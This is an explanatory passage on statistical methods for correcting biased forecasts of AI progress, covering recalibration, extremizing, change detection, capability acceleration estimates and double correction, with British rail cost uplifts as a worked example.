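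Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared logistic recalibration and isotonic regression on an AI forecasting system's answers to 498 questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. When they tested each method on one question at a time after fitting it to all the others, logistic recalibration lowered the score by 6.1% and isotonic regression by 3.8%. When they fitted both to an older collection of questions instead, the reductions shrank to 3.2% and 0.5%, a larger loss for isotonic regression, the more flexible method.

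There have so far been too few AI questions to estimate even a slope reliably. Prieto fitted one to 23 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus series on AI that ran in late 2019 and early 2020. The best-fitting slope was about 2.1, which suggests the forecasts were underconfident, but the 95% range ran from 1.0 to 6.9. A slope of 1.0 would leave a forecast of 30% unchanged, while a slope of 6.9 would lower it to 0.3%.

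### What "yes" has to mean

An intercept raises or lowers the probability of "yes", so it can represent a bias about AI only if "yes" means faster progress on every question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI winning Mathematical Olympiad gold and 95% to the best MATH score staying below 55%. Both forecasts underestimated progress. But with the questions worded this way, the signed errors are +0.977 and −0.95, which average nearly zero, so an analyst would see no bias.

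Rewording the second question to ask whether the score will reach 55% changes the forecast to 5% and the error to +0.95, which has the same sign as the error on the first question. Adding an intercept of 2 to the log-odds would then raise the forecast from 5% to 28%. With the original wording, the same intercept would raise the forecast from 95% to 99.3%, leaving only 0.7% for the outcome that occurred.

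An analyst who fits a slope without an intercept doesn't need to code which answer means faster progress, because pushing 95% towards 100% for one answer is the same as pushing 5% towards zero for the other. Fitting an intercept does require this coding, so the analyst has to leave out questions where neither answer means faster progress, such as which of two companies will have the better model.

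If every question in the batch was originally worded so that "yes" meant faster progress, the analyst cannot tell from the intercept whether forecasters underestimate AI or are reluctant to say yes to anything. The analyst can separate the two by mixing the wordings and then recoding the answers in a common direction.

### Why averages are too timid

A crowd forecast made by averaging many people's probabilities tends to be too close to 50%, even if each person is well calibrated. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to two causes.

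One reason the average of several people's probabilities can be too close to 50% is that probabilities are limited to between 0% and 100%. Suppose the best possible forecast is 90%, and three people estimate it with errors of −2, 0 and +2 in log-odds. Their forecasts will be 55%, 90% and 98.5%. The errors cancel in log-odds, but the average of the three probabilities is only 81%, because there is much more room below 90% than above it. The median is still 90%, and so is the result of averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability.

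The other cause also affects the median. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence and sensibly gives a less extreme probability because of what might be missing. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads at 67%. If two people each see a different flip land heads, both will say 67%, and their average will also be 67%. But together they have seen two heads, so the right answer is 75%.

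Extremizing corrects this underconfidence by moving the average further from 50%. It is usually logistic recalibration with a slope above 1 and no intercept. In the coin example, a slope of about 1.6 turns 67% into 75%. Baron and colleagues considered an intercept but left it out because some of their questions, such as which party would win an election, had no side that counted as the event happening. That was sensible for questions about world politics, but it means that the standard correction for crowds cannot remove a bias about the pace of AI.

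### How much extremizing has gained

Baron and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament on international events, which had 1,973 forecasters in its first year. On each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise, and they looked for the slope that gave the best Brier score over 80 two-option questions.

| Group | Combined by | Best slope | Reduction in Brier score |
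|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

The results fit this explanation. Medians needed less extremizing than means, because the first cause does not affect medians. Forecasts from people who thought they knew more also needed less extremizing than forecasts from people who thought they knew little.

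The size of the gains is less certain, because Baron and colleagues chose each slope using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. They also dropped a question that seemed misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would therefore make it worse. When they recalculated the slopes leaving out one question at a time, the variation implied a standard error of roughly 0.5 in the slope for the experts' mean.

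*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a similar correction with a single adjustable parameter, which reduces the risk of overfitting. The correction beat several widely used ways of combining probabilities when tested on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

Taking the slope from theory avoids choosing it in hindsight. For estimates of quantities, Neyman and Roughgarden derived the factor that does best in the worst case, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. For large crowds it is √3, or about 1.73. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied this factor to log-odds by analogy. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, this lowered the Brier score of the average from 0.116 to 0.111, an improvement of about 4%.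 A slope fitted to those same questions did no better.

### Extreme compared with what?

Moving forecasts away from 50% makes sense if 50% is where everyone would have started without evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure extremeness from the base rate instead. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Extremizing away from a base rate means

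corrected log-odds = base + b × (average log-odds − base),

where "base" is the base rate in log-odds. This is logistic recalibration with an intercept of (1 − b) × base. Of the Metaculus questions in Sevilla's test, 36% resolved yes, and extremizing away from 36% lowered the Brier score further, to 0.106. Sevilla concedes that this is partly hindsight, as nobody knew the 36% in advance, though the rate had been fairly stable over time.

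Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that forecasters who share information need less extremizing. In the coin example, suppose two experts each see two heads and say 75%. If they saw four different flips, the correct combined forecast is 83%. If they had one flip in common, they saw three heads in total, and the correct forecast is 80%. If they saw the same two flips, the correct forecast is 75%, so no extremizing is needed.

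The average of experts' probabilities is sometimes too extreme because it counts shared evidence twice. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a coin lands heads, each starting from a uniform prior. Both see the same flip, a head, and then one sees another head while the other sees a tail. Their estimates are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. But the three flips together are two heads and a tail, for which the correct estimate is 60%.

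People who forecast AI mostly read the same announcements and benchmark results, and on public platforms they can see one another's forecasts. A recalibration slope fitted to forecasts from a world politics tournament may therefore be too steep for AI forecasts.

### The Olympiad forecast

The difference between slope and intercept matters most when a confident forecast turns out wrong. Here is what each would have done to the forecasts of Olympiad gold by 2025:

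| Group | Stated | b = 2, a = 0 | b = 1, a = 2 | b = 2, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.06% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.9% | 41% | 6% |

AI did win gold, so extremizing would have made a bad forecast much worse, moving the superforecasters' odds against a gold from about 42 to 1 to about 1,800 to 1. The Brier score would rise only from 0.955 to 0.999, because its maximum is 1. The logarithmic score, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would double from 3.8 to 7.5.

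The last column shows that adding an intercept to an already extremized crowd forecast may not be enough. The slope first doubles the forecast's distance from 50%, and the intercept of 2 then recovers only part of the loss, so an analyst has to fit the slope and intercept together.

One surprising event does not show that 2 is the right intercept, or that any intercept is needed. Raising 2.3% to 15% improves the average Brier score only if events of this kind happen more than about 9% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 3% of the time, the superforecasters' 2.3% was close to right and they were unlucky.

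The harm from extremizing also depends on using 50% as the starting point. If forecasters would have said 1% before looking at any evidence, 2.3% was a move upwards, and extremizing away from 1% with a slope of 2 would have raised it to about 5%. But few AI questions have a base rate that forecasters would agree on, and 50% is the usual default.

A larger crowd would not have solved the problem either. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, used data from geopolitical tournaments to separate the ways in which combining forecasts improves accuracy. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias.

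### Recalibrating AI forecasters

AI forecasting systems now use the same corrections. The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten AI agents that search the news separately and each give a probability. Another agent looks for disagreements among the ten and searches again to resolve them. The system then applies logistic recalibration with a slope of √3 and no intercept.

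The ten agents are copies of one model, so pooling separate evidence is a weaker reason for extremizing their forecasts than it is for people's. Alur and colleagues give a different reason: language models give overly cautious probabilities. When asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month, a model estimated a 98% chance, then lowered it to 97% to allow for the unexpected. A slope of √3 turns 97% into 99.8%. On the 498 questions, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Alur and colleagues fixed the slope in advance to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. The fixed slope did almost as well as one fitted to those questions and clearly better than one fitted to the older collection.

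They also recalibrated the forecasts of superforecasters who had answered the same questions, and the best slope was 1.72, almost exactly √3. This correction, fitted to a broad mix of questions, would have lowered superforecasters' Olympiad forecast from 2.3% to about 0.15%.

AI forecasters can also be biased in one direction, which a slope correction will not fix. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that all three gave probabilities of yes that were too high on average. The average errors were −0.118 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, −0.071 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and −0.140 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with error defined as outcome minus forecast (the reverse of Spiro's definition). Events that a model forecast at about 50% usually happened less than half the time.

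The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging three models reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since any two forecasters will both miss badly when an unlikely event happens. Even if the models' random errors were independent, averaging would not remove a bias in the same direction.

Carrying these biases over to questions about AI progress would be a mistake, because Spiro did not code the questions so that "yes" meant faster progress, and most were about other subjects. On the two dozen technology questions, the models' average error was −0.249. Cancelling an error of that size in forecasts near 50% requires an intercept of about −1.1, which would lower the Olympiad forecast to 0.8%. The Metaculus crowd's error on technology was −0.250 on 16 questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and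 +0.081 on eight resolved afterwards. With so few questions, the change of sign may be due to chance, but it does not support a fixed correction in either direction.

The three models in Spiro's test are now several generations old. In principle, a developer can measure a new model's bias immediately by running it on old questions, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain and correct on them. Search tools can also leak outcomes. Alur and colleagues set theirs to return nothing published after the forecast date, but estimate that about 1.65% of the results still revealed later information.

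## How can one tell that past errors no longer predict future ones?

Every correction learned from resolved questions assumes that the errors are stationary, meaning that the process generating them stays the same. After a lasting change in that process (a regime change), the analyst may keep applying the old correction even though the bias has grown, vanished or changed sign. One surprising miss is poor evidence of such a change, because it could be bad luck. Statistical tests can combine the evidence from many errors, but small changes take a long time to detect, and AI forecasts produce few independent outcomes.

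### The cumulative-sum rule

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum rule in 1954, and factories still use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The analyst first standardises each new error,

z = (error − old average) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the old errors, and then updates two running totals that both start at zero:

U = max(0, previous U + z − k)

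D = max(0, previous D − z − k).

U grows when errors are higher than they used to be, and D grows when they are lower. Subtracting k each time stops ordinary noise from building up. The rule signals a change when either total exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the shift one wants to detect, because this gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.5, and a common choice for h is 5.

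Take the forecaster from the first section, whose errors had an average of +6 points and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that AI progress speeds up after the third new forecast and the bias rises to +16:

| New forecast | Error | z | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | +11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | +18 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | +12 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | +25 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 7 | +9 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
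| 8 | +21 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | +17 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | +14 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 11 | +24 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

D stays at zero throughout. U passes 5 at the eleventh error, the eighth since the shift, although no single error was even two standard deviations above the old average. The eight errors since U was last at zero average +17.5, a first estimate of the new bias. Such estimates tend to be too high, because a run of unusually large errors makes an alarm more likely.

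### How long detection takes

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of observations before an alarm under two rules. One is the cumulative-sum rule (k = 0.5, h = 5), and the other is a simpler rule that triggers an alarm when a single error is more than three standard deviations from the old average.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Single large error |
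|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If AI forecasts provide one independent round of errors a year, the cumulative-sum rule needs about a decade to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Asking more questions in each round makes the average less noisy, but it doesn't remove shocks that affect all the answers at once.

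These settings are too cautious for annual forecasts, which don't require limiting false alarms to one every 465 years. By a standard approximation, lowering h to 4 reduces the average delay to about eight rounds, with a false alarm about every 170 rounds. Lowering it to 2 reduces the delay to between four and five rounds, with a false alarm about every 20. An analyst who can investigate an alarm with little effort might reasonably accept that rate.

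The published figures also assume that the analyst knows the old average exactly. An average of eight past errors has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations. If the estimate is wrong by that much, the rule with h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 80 observations instead of every 465.

### Has the correction stopped working?

Economists often test whether forecasts have become worse instead of whether the average error has shifted. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as significantly worse performance on new data than on the data used to fit the model. In the simplest version of their test, the analyst subtracts the average squared error in the fitting period from each new squared error and tests whether the differences average more than zero. They found a breakdown in forecasts of American inflation based on the Phillips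 curve, which links inflation to unemployment. They connected the breakdown to changes in the volatility of inflation and in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates.

Forecasts usually look somewhat worse on new data even if nothing has changed. In the first section's example, an average estimated from eight errors leaves a mean squared error of 87.5 on those eight and an expected 112.5 on the next one. A test for a regime change has to allow for that difference.

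A breakdown test can also miss a correction that has become harmful. Suppose the forecaster's bias falls from 6 points to zero while the standard deviation of the random errors falls from 10 to 8. Adding the old 6-point correction now gives an expected squared error of 36 + 64 = 100, the same as when the correction removed the whole bias. The test would show no deterioration, but the uncorrected forecasts would have an expected squared error of only 64. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes more generally that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

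Giacomini and Rossi's later fluctuation test compares two forecasts directly, such as the corrected and uncorrected ones. It averages the difference in their squared errors over a moving window and signals when this average leaves a band around zero. The band is wider than it would be for a single comparison because, with many windows, some will look unusual by chance.

As with climate models, a constant correction helps only while more than half of the old bias remains. A correction of 6 points therefore stops helping once the average uncorrected error falls to +3. A small correction can do harm for a long time before anyone can prove it. If the bias has vanished and the standard deviation is still 10 points, it takes about 45 errors for the expected average of zero to be two standard errors below +3.

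### Old errors can still be useful

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it is often a mistake to discard all the errors from before a break. Old errors bias the new estimate, but they also make it less noisy.

Suppose there are n₁ errors from before the break and n₂ from after it, with the same standard deviation s, and the break changed the bias by d. Averaging all the errors gives a better estimate of the new bias than averaging only the new ones if

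d² < s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With eight old errors, two new ones and a standard deviation of 10 points, including the old errors improves the estimate of the current bias if the bias changed by less than 7.9 points. If it changed by 5 points, the expected squared error is 26 using all ten errors and 50 using only the new ones. With eight new errors instead of two, the limit falls to 5 points. Long archives of weather forecasts often remained useful after a model update because the additional data reduced random error by more than the change in bias distorted the estimate.

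Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, there are few new data, and the random errors have become larger since the break. If the break is very large, or the old errors were much noisier than the new ones, using only the new data is better.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate both the size and the date of the break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the results depended heavily on how well the date was estimated. One of their remedies is to average forecasts from several windows of different lengths. They expect this to work better than choosing a single window when the break is small.

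### Exponential forgetting

Another way to avoid choosing a date is to let old errors fade gradually. The Kalman filter from the section on weather does this if its gain is held constant at λ:

bias estimate = λ × latest error + λ(1 − λ) × the one before + λ(1 − λ)² × the one before that + …

In a long record, the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of

(2 − λ)/λ

independent errors. The table shows how quickly the estimate responds to a sudden shift in the bias, and the expected squared error of the corrected forecast if there is no shift and the standard deviation is 10.

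| λ | Effective number of errors | Rounds to absorb 90% of a shift | Expected squared error, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 22 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 11 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 133 |

The effective number of errors is lower when the record is short. With eight past errors and λ = 0.2, it is about 6.4 if the analyst rescales the weights to sum to one.

Gradually forgetting past errors does not shorten the delay in detecting a change. An analyst can also signal a change when the weighted average moves too far from its old value. With λ = 0.2 and the same rate of false alarms, this takes 10.4 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, as long as the cumulative-sum rule takes. Forgetting still helps because the correction starts to adjust before there is enough evidence for an alarm.

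### Did the forecaster change, or did AI progress?

An error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it can change because AI progress has changed or because the forecaster has, and the two changes can cancel. The four percentage-score errors in the AI Digest survey for 2025 averaged +6.6 points, compared with +11.6 in Steinhardt's first contest, even though AI progress had sped up in between. Errors therefore need not grow when progress accelerates, though this comparison can't show why the average was lower, because the forecasters and benchmarks differed.

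An analyst can tell whether the forecasters have improved or progress has sped up by comparing the forecasters with a fixed rule, such as extending the trend of the previous two years. For example, a panel's forecasts and the rule's might both have been 8 points too low on average. If the panel's are now only 1 point too low while the rule's are still 8 points too low, the panel has probably improved, and the old correction would make its forecasts too high. If both are now 20 points too low, progress has probably sped up, and the old correction is too small. The comparison is most informative soon after a change, because the rule also adjusts once its two years of data contain only the faster trend.

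By the end of 2025, for example, Todd had corrected the two mistakes described earlier, about the trend and the scale. Todd's later forecasts were more accurate, so errors from early 2025 would be a poor basis for correcting them.

### The acceleration of 2024

Progress itself changed in 2024. To measure it over several years, researchers need a scale that doesn't run out when AI systems master a benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks by fitting

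log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

to results from 179 AI models. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record on this index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15. With only 17 records, the estimates are rough. The 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. By an approximate calculation, the data favour a break over a single straight line by a factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence.

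The break was much harder to see at the time. By the start of September 2024, only three models had set a record since 8 April. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted then would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Later in September, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's original time-horizon study reported a possible speed-up in March 2025, about 11 months after the estimated break, and Epoch AI's analysis used another nine months of data. Neither had to wait a decade, because both tracked AI models, which set new records several times a year, rather than forecasts that had yet to resolve.

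Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, detection took two to three months if all models sped up. But when there was no acceleration, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of five and the method caught all of them, about 40% of its alarms would be correct. On the actual data, the method estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up, just below their alarm threshold of 2.

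Later data strengthened the case for a break but narrowed its scope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability, fitting each curve to earlier results and scoring its predictions of later ones. Three measures showed a clear acceleration, best described by a separate line for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, so a larger correction for those subjects may not suit forecasts about other work.

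A change in the rate of progress also calls for a correction that grows with the length of the forecast. On Epoch AI's figures, a forecast that extended the old trend would be about 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. A forecast halfway between the two trends, like many of Todd's in early 2025, would be 7 points too low after two years if the faster trend continued, and 7 points too high if progress returned to the old one. If both were equally likely, the halfway forecast would have half the expected squared error of a forecast that followed either trend, about 51 instead of 101. The hedge was sensible, but the faster trend continued, so everyone who hedged this way was too low.

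Forecasters may now face the same choice. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

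## What happens when forecasters have already adjusted for their known bias?

A bias can shrink because forecasters learn about it. A forecaster who has read that AI forecasts tend to be too low may raise their next one, and an analyst who knows the same history may then raise it again. This is double correction, which means applying an outside correction to a forecast that the forecaster has already adjusted for the same bias.

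### How much self-correction is too much?

Suppose forecasters had a bias of b and have since removed a share r of it. Their remaining bias is (1 − r)b. An analyst who still adds the whole of b leaves an average error of

(1 − r)b − b = −rb.

As in the earlier cases of a shrinking bias, the correction makes the forecasts worse once r exceeds one half. The table shows forecasters whose forecasts used to be 10 points too low, on questions with an average outcome of 50%.

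| Share of bias already removed | Forecast | Error | Forecast after adding 10 points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | +10 | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 42.5% | +7.5 | 52.5% | −2.5 |
| 50% | 45% | +5 | 55% | −5 |
| 75% | 47.5% | +2.5 | 57.5% | −7.5 |
| All | 50% | 0 | 60% | −10 |

The limit of one half assumes that the analyst knows the old bias exactly. An estimate from n past errors with standard deviation s adds noise, so the full correction helps only if

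r < 1/2 − s²/(2nb²).

In the first section's example, with a bias of 6 points, a standard deviation of 10 and eight past errors, the limit is about one third.

Analysts usually don't know how much of the bias forecasters have already removed. To minimize expected squared error, they should correct for the amount they expect to remain. Suppose forecasters are equally likely to have removed all of a 10-point bias or none of it. Adding 5 points leaves an error of 5 in either case, for a squared error of 25. Adding either the full 10 points or nothing is exactly right half the time and off by 10 points the other half, for an expected squared error of 50.

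### Contingency in British rail estimates

The best-documented case is British rail. *Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, examined 2,050 Network Rail projects whose median final cost was £509,000. For early-stage projects, Network Rail made two separate adjustments for optimism to the same basic estimate. It added the government's 66% uplift to judge whether a project was worth building, and its own 60% contingency allowance to set the budget. At later stages, it set the budget using a quantified risk assessment based on engineers' ranges for each cost. The table shows how far final costs exceeded the budget estimates, which included these allowances.

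| Stage | Allowance in the estimate | Average further overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of output | 60% | 3% |
| Feasibility | 40% | 17% |
| Choice of option | Risk assessment | 18% |
| Development of option | Risk assessment | 9% |
| Detailed design | Risk assessment | 4% |

Across all stages, the average further overrun was 7%. A project with a basic estimate of £10 million would begin with a budget of £16 million and cost about £16.5 million on average. An analyst who mistook the £16 million for an unadjusted estimate and added the 66% uplift would get £26.6 million, which is 61% above the average cost.

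Forecasters can easily correct for the same bias twice if they apply a published bias figure to an estimate that already includes contingency. De Reyck and colleagues measured their early-stage figure of 64% against the basic estimate, which excludes contingency. In a note on the study, the Department for Transport warned that, for this reason, a measured optimism bias of 20% does not mean that planners underforecast costs by 20%.

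The 64% overrun on the basic estimate is less certain than the 3% overrun beyond the allowance. Network Rail did not record its allowances separately, so De Reyck and colleagues assumed that staff had followed the guidelines on average. If staff had added 40% at the first stage instead of 60%, the overrun on the basic estimate would have been 44%. The 3% doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is a safer basis for correcting estimates that already contain an allowance.

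The 7% is an average of projects that need different corrections. Projects run by Network Rail alone had no further overrun on average, while those run by a consortium had an average further overrun of 12%. The allowances had already removed the whole bias for the first group, so any extra uplift would have made its estimates worse.

De Reyck and colleagues recommended keeping uplifts for the early stages and eventually relying on risk assessment alone for the later ones. They attributed the remaining overruns to engineers' ranges being too narrow, and proposed uplifts of 18%, 9% and 4% until the ranges improved. Adding these uplifts to a risk assessment does not correct for the same bias twice, because they were derived from estimates that already included a risk assessment. The Department for Transport's *TAG A1.2 Cost Estimation* tells planners to use both methods, since a risk assessment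 covers identified risks and an uplift covers unforeseen ones. Using both avoids double correction if the uplift was also derived from estimates that included a risk assessment.

Analysts can also err by dropping a correction because a team has promised to deal with its own optimism. For the first phase of HS2, a high-speed railway from London, the UK Department for Transport used detailed risk assessments instead of percentage uplifts. An LSE blog post argues that cancelling the adjustment because plans are detailed reintroduces optimism, since nobody can foresee everything in so large a project. If a team has removed only 20% of its bias, an analyst who assumes it has removed all of it leaves the other 80% uncorrected.

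### How people respond to a known allowance

In 2017 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries asked for a review of optimism-bias adjustments, objecting that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). Correcting a forecast twice can do this. Suppose two railways would each produce benefits of £180 million, and final costs are usually 40% above the basic estimate. One team has a basic estimate of £100 million, adds 40% itself and submits £140 million. The other submits its basic estimate of £120 million. At that rate, the railways will cost £140 million and £168 million, but a ministry that adds 40% to both submissions will expect £196 million and £168 million. It will build the second railway and reject the first because its expected cost exceeds its benefits, even though the first would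 cost £28 million less.

Managers may also spend an allowance because it is there. At the first stage in De Reyck and colleagues' data, 26% of projects ended up costing exactly the budget estimate, far more than chance would produce. Managers may have spent money they didn't need, or cut the project to fit the budget. Unnecessary spending also makes later uplifts too large. If a project with a basic estimate of £10 million could have cost £14 million but uses its whole £16 million budget, the recorded overrun is 60% instead of 40%. De Reyck and colleagues therefore advise against adding uplifts to individual budgets. They would use the uplift to test the business case, as the department now does, and to set a central reserve for the whole portfolio.

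Planners who expect an uplift could instead lower their basic estimate. Suppose they believe a railway will cost £120 million, and the ministry adds 40% to estimates and rejects anything above £140 million. The ministry would raise an honest estimate to £168 million and reject it, but would accept a submission of £100 million, which becomes exactly £140 million. If the railway then costs £168 million, the measured overrun is 68%, so the next uplift will be higher and later planners will have more reason to submit a low estimate.

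The British studies do not directly test whether this happens. De Reyck and colleagues found that projects from before 2009 needed significantly different uplifts from later ones, but Network Rail introduced a standard system for estimating costs between 2006 and 2008, which may also explain the difference. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Reducing the gap between cost estimates and outturns for major infrastructure projects* reports that the government often cuts contingency to "save" money, which gives planners the opposite incentive, to hide an allowance inside the basic estimate.

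### Signs that AI forecasters have corrected themselves

AI forecasters have had a public warning since mid-2022, when the MATH result far exceeded the forecasts in Steinhardt's first contest. At least one participant in that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited the contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", in a comment that *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reproduces.

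Steinhardt had also underestimated progress in the first round, and made new forecasts for the second with a group of machine-learning researchers. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes their reasoning. Extending the recent trend on MATH gave 85%, and assuming that progress would slow to 60% of its previous rate gave 71%. They combined these figures with estimates of how much particular improvements might add, and Steinhardt then moved the result towards the higher Metaculus median. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. But two questions are too few to show that a bias has gone, and the improvement could be due to the hour the group spent on the exercise rather than to any deliberate allowance for past errors.

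The survey for 2025 produced median forecasts close to the outcomes on several benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. The FrontierMath median also depended on when people answered. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before o3. Their median turned out to be at least 16 points too low. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before o3 and 275 afterwards. With more early answers, the combined median would probably have been too low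 instead of almost exactly right.

Todd's account of fixing two mistakes by the end of 2025 is more specific because it names the errors in reasoning. Most of the LEAP panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach about three hours by the end of 2026. Todd expected six hours, and that forecast looked on track in October. Todd's revenue forecast for 2026 may prove too high, so a further upward correction might already make the forecasts worse. But this is one forecaster's assessment of a few forecasts, most of which were still unresolved.

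### Signs that they have not

The Forecasting Research Institute published evidence in September 2025 that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's test scores. Two or three months later, the median expert forecast on its LEAP panel was again far too low, this time for LiveCodeBench Pro. Panellists could have read the earlier evidence, but either few of them acted on it or they adjusted too little.

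Cotra's adjustment to the forecast for 2026 was too small. In January, the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had chosen a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. By November, AI systems could complete tasks of about 40 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment from 20 to 24 hours covered only about a quarter of the distance to 40 (r ≈ 0.26), so an outside correction would still have helped. The miss was not extreme, since 40 hours was about Cotra's 80th percentile.

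In August, Cotra estimated on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but declined to automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme developments. The milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Forecast errors on these milestones may therefore overstate the bias in forecasts of AI's wider effects.

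Other forecasters have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Raising that forecast to correct for other people's underestimates would have made it worse. But the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that AI's progress in programming had been faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months, so a downward correction based on the 2025 error would soon have been in the wrong direction.

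### Learning or a different mix of people?

A smaller average error does not show that forecasters have learned, because the mix of forecasters may have changed. Suppose cautious forecasters are 12 points too low on average and bullish ones have no bias. If three quarters of a panel is cautious, the mean forecast is 9 points too low. If only one quarter of the next panel is cautious, it is 3 points too low. The bias has fallen by two thirds although no forecaster has changed, and it will return if the panel goes back to its old mix. The cautious forecasters' estimates still need a correction of 12 points, which would be smaller if those forecasters had learned.

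Steinhardt's contests, the AI Digest survey and LEAP used different people, questions and dates, so we cannot use them to tell these explanations apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 LEAP panellists who answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Experts raised their average forecast by 0.20 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Because the same people answered both times, a change of membership cannot explain the increases. But the panellists may have been reacting to news instead of correcting a known bias, and nobody will know for years whether the new forecasts are more accurate.

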